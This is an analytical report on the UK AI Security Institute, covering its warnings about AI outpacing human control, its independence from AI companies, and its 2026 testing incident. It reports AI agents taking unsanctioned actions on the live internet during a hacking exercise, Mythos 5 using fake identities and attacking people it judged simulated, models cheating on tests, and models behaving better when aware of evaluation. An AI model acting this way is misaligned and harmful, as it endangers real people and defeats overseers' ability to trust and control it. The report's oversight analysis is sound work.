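The institute's assessment of the danger has become much starker. In their letter to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, but were highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

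According to the letter, the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). A bill might easily take a year to pass, and at the February rate the length of those tasks would more than quadruple in that time. An Act that listed specific dangerous abilities could therefore be out of date when it came into force, which supports the committee's call for more flexible regulation.

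Pre-release testing, whether voluntary or compulsory, would also come too late for the danger described in the warning about self-improvement. A company that uses a powerful model to build the next one may be taking the most serious risk months before it has anything to sell. The committee's proposed controls on training and internal use suit this danger better, but they would interfere much more with the companies' research.

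Burnham responded to the letter by asking the companies to be transparent and calling for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham wants an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The standards could eventually help with the problem of definitions, because a regulator would need standards like these before it could justify blocking a release.

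### What Leung argued in 2023

Leung supported stronger government powers in print before she joined the institute. While at OpenAI, she co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) with Toby Shevlane and colleagues. They proposed testing whether models have dangerous capabilities and how likely they are to use them harmfully, and using the results to decide whether to train or deploy a model. They also suggested that governments require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose systems and include these evaluations in deployment regulations, so that developers would not deploy models posing extreme risks.

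She was also one of the lead writers of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), with Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They called industry self-regulation an important first step, but argued that government would have to intervene to create standards and make companies comply. They wanted developers to register and report information so that regulators would know what was being developed. They also discussed letting supervisory authorities penalise companies and requiring licences for frontier models. These measures go further than the power to require access, which the institute lacks, and are close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed three years later.

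Leung may not have agreed with every part of this, since the paper had 24 authors and a note that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. But she was one of its lead writers, so she probably accepted its central argument that voluntary measures would not be enough.

Ministers chose to make the institute voluntary, so her later work there does not show that she changed her mind. The institute put into practice much of what the 2023 papers recommended on evaluation, while the proposals on enforcement were for Parliament to act on. No frontier AI law was passed during her 13 months as the prime minister's adviser, but that is weak evidence of her views because such advice is normally confidential. Her remark to the New York Times about the speed of AI compared with governments could be an argument for giving the government more power, or for keeping a research team that can start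 work on a new model without waiting for an Act of Parliament.

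## How independent the institute is of the companies it tests

Leung helped write those 2023 papers while she worked for a company that the institute now tests. Her move to the institute is its best-known link to the AI industry. But staff are only part of the worry about independence. An institute that needs developers' goodwill may avoid offending them, whoever works there. Ministers can also narrow its remit to exclude some of the harms the companies cause.

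### Staff from the companies

The institute has a good reason to hire from AI companies, since few other people have worked on frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it as a success that the institute has brought top technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. But the pay gap gives those staff a reason to leave for a company later, and someone who hopes to work at OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass it. Staff who came from an AI company may also still own shares in it, because these companies often pay people partly in shares.

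Civil service rules address both problems in general terms. Officials must declare interests that could conflict with their duties, and some need approval before they take an outside job. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the institute applies these rules. When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new posts in September 2026, it did not mention her financial interests or any arrangement to keep her out of decisions about OpenAI. This omission is not evidence that she owns shares in the company or that no such arrangement existed.

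Leung does not appear to have spoken publicly about how her time at OpenAI bears on her work at the institute, or about the institute's independence. The closest she has come is her support in 2023 for rules that would have bound her own employer. The institute's results under her technical leadership do not suggest favouritism. Its testers broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in August 2026 it publicly named an OpenAI model that had misbehaved in one of its tests.

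The sharpest recent dispute about moves between government and AI companies involved Matt Clifford, not the institute's staff. Clifford was the prime minister's AI adviser before Leung and left in July 2025, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). In September 2026 it emerged that he was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the research agency ARIA. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to Narayan. Clifford resigned from ARIA within days.

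In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne then asked what checks the government had made. Anthropic had said that Clifford would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with the business department. Byrne wanted ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict, and asked whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

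Byrne's letter says the government reportedly agreed to the arrangement at first. If so, it was willing to let a public official work for an AI company as long as he stood aside from some decisions. That is a fairly relaxed standard. Although none of this is evidence against anyone at the institute, it is a reason to want more detail about how the institute handles its staff's conflicts of interest.

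### Goodwill and publication

The institute formally decides what to publish, because its founding paper allowed it to share its findings as it thought appropriate. In practice it also has to consider the companies. The terms of its agreements with them are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer may read a report in advance, ask for changes or delay its publication.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a developer needs time to fix flaws and will not share details of its safeguards if competitors might see them. However, a clause written for those purposes could also let a company withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing. The government could resolve much of this concern by releasing the terms that govern what the institute can publish, without the technical details.

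The government also deals with these companies outside testing. In 2025 it signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered cooperation on AI security, the use of AI in public services and investment in Britain. The institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business have also backed the Alignment Project, which the institute runs to fund research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

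The fund supports outside researchers, so a company could not stop a test by withdrawing its contribution. The memorandums probably create more pressure. A government that wants a company to build data centres has a reason to avoid quarrelling with it in public, even if the institute's researchers do not care. Leung's job as the prime minister's adviser combined the same aims.

The institute's published findings are harsher than one would expect if this dependence had made it timid. It has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It also found that every frontier model it tested for cheating did cheat, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. In August 2026 it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the source of most of the misbehaviour in a test that went wrong, which risked offending a company whose models it needed. Anthropic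 decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later, which may or may not have been related.

The published record is limited evidence of the institute's independence, because nobody outside can compare it with what the institute kept back. A finding that covers every leading model, like the aggregate results in the 2025 trends report, also puts less pressure on each company than one that names a single product. The best evidence would be a list of every model tested, with the dates on which the institute told the developer about each serious problem and the developer fixed it. The institute could publish most of that after the fixes without helping attackers.

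### The change of name

Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the institute's change of name in a letter to Onwurah ten days after announcing it. He wrote that the new one better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was addressing through other programmes.

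Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He was still concerned about AI systems acting against people's wishes, and told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Critics objected to what he had left out. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included both safety and security in the institute's remit. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's work, and warned that this could leave it failing to address a range of harms to people and society.

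Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain moved away from AI safety to align with new US priorities. She points to changes in the institute's public materials, where "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts" and references to unequal outcomes disappeared. She concludes that the institute now focuses only on security risks.

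The critics are right about bias, because Kyle said so himself. Rachovitsa's broader conclusion is too strong, though. The institute has since published a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, and it investigates models that take harmful actions nobody asked for. Such unintentional risks fall under safety by her own definition.

Later evidence has cast doubt on Kyle's assurance that others would deal with bias. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported hearing about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee also found gaps between regulators that leave people without redress. The institute might not have filled those gaps, since it tests general-purpose models and many of the harms come from how an employer or public body uses a particular system.

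Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, raised a different objection in response to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI companies were offering their models for military use at the time. She welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute would investigate the risks, including weaknesses that let an adversary extract sensitive training data. But she warned against superficial checks that would give military AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

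The institute does not declare any system safe, because its founding paper rules that out. Companies can still cite the institute to reassure people, as Google did when it defended Gemini 2.5. Khlaaf's condition would be hard to meet, because a tester fully insulated from OpenAI would have had to run the GPT-5 tests without the company's help.

The narrower remit probably makes the institute more dependent on the companies. A researcher can test a public chatbot for bias without anyone's permission, but the institute can't test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon unless the developer provides access, preferably with the safeguards off. Still, ministers narrowed the remit, and the evidence suggests they were motivated more by national security and good relations with Washington than by lobbying from the companies.

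### The Lords warning about capture

In February 2024, a year before the institute changed its name, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. The warning was mainly about competition rather than the institute. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee feared that a few large firms would control the market for language models and stifle newcomers, as had happened with other internet services.

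The committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. It also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorism and child sexual exploitation material. Kyle's changes a year later partly followed that advice, although the decision to leave out bias fits poorly with the committee's wish for a broader approach.

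The warning is still relevant to the institute in one respect. If a few companies control the best models, the institute has fewer alternatives when one refuses access, and each refusal limits its testing more.

### Who checks the tester

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own hacking exercises, AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected or targeted real people and organisations. It found no evidence of resulting harm. In its *Incident Report*, the institute accepted that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

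Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at full strength. They had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models. The institute says they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

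The institute had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has since promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

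The report was frank and came only a week after the discovery. But the institute itself found the problem, investigated it and decided how much to disclose. It said it intended to work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit that also evaluates AI models, but the two had yet to settle the scope. Such a review would be useful, though METR would depend on the institute's cooperation much as the institute depends on the developers'.

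The government told Parliament about the incident on 7 September. Its written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer. The select committee later called for mandatory incident reporting, mainly for developers. A law that covered only developers would miss the institute, a public body that runs the same models with fewer safeguards, so it would make sense to put the institute under the same duty.

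### Two investigations of the same incident

The incident also tested the institute's independence, because the institute and Anthropic each had an interest in blaming the other. According to CNN (2026), Anthropic stressed on the day of the disclosure that the test had used "deliberately permissive conditions". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said much the same about its model. The description was fair, and the institute had used the same words.

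The conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because under the same conditions Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in about 21% of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%).

In its investigation, published alongside the institute's in October, Anthropic described the worst of its model's behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

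In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They recommended that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when its reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a simulation. This makes it harder for developers to dismiss a bad result as a product of the test.

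The two investigations both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differed on whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being evaluated. The difference matters to Anthropic. Better training would mean progress on the problem, but a model that behaves well because it notices the test may behave worse elsewhere.

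This is some of the best evidence that the institute can reach its own conclusions. It did not just adopt the company's account, and it published its own findings when it had only just regained access to unreleased models. The evidence is weaker because the two organisations published on the same day, so they had presumably coordinated to some extent, and because the institute could reduce its own embarrassment by stressing the model's faults. But it had already admitted its part in August. It also found similar problems in models from other developers, so its findings could annoy those companies too.

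### Answering to Parliament

Independence from the companies would matter less if nobody could hold the institute to account. On 7 September 2026, Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete that the institute had been slow to meet his committee. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee asked in July for a meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, but heard nothing definite for almost two months. He said the institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be unavailable.

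Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a sitting week and a response by 15 September. The institute has a partial excuse, since it moved to the Cabinet Office on 22 July and discovered the testing incident six days later. But the incident gave MPs more reason to want a meeting, and suggesting a workable date would not have taken long.

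The institute had answered the original request only with the unsuitable date. If it replied to Byrne's complaint in writing, the reply does not appear to be public. Narayan, who had received a copy of the complaint, told Byrne on 23 September that he welcomed a hearing on AI security, but he was answering a different letter. De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The Cabinet Office's top official appeared beside him.

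The delay looks more like poor organisation than an attempt to avoid scrutiny, and the committee still called the institute's work invaluable a month later. But MPs often depend on ministers to learn what the institute has found. Burnham read them parts of the institute's November letter before he published it, as the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows.
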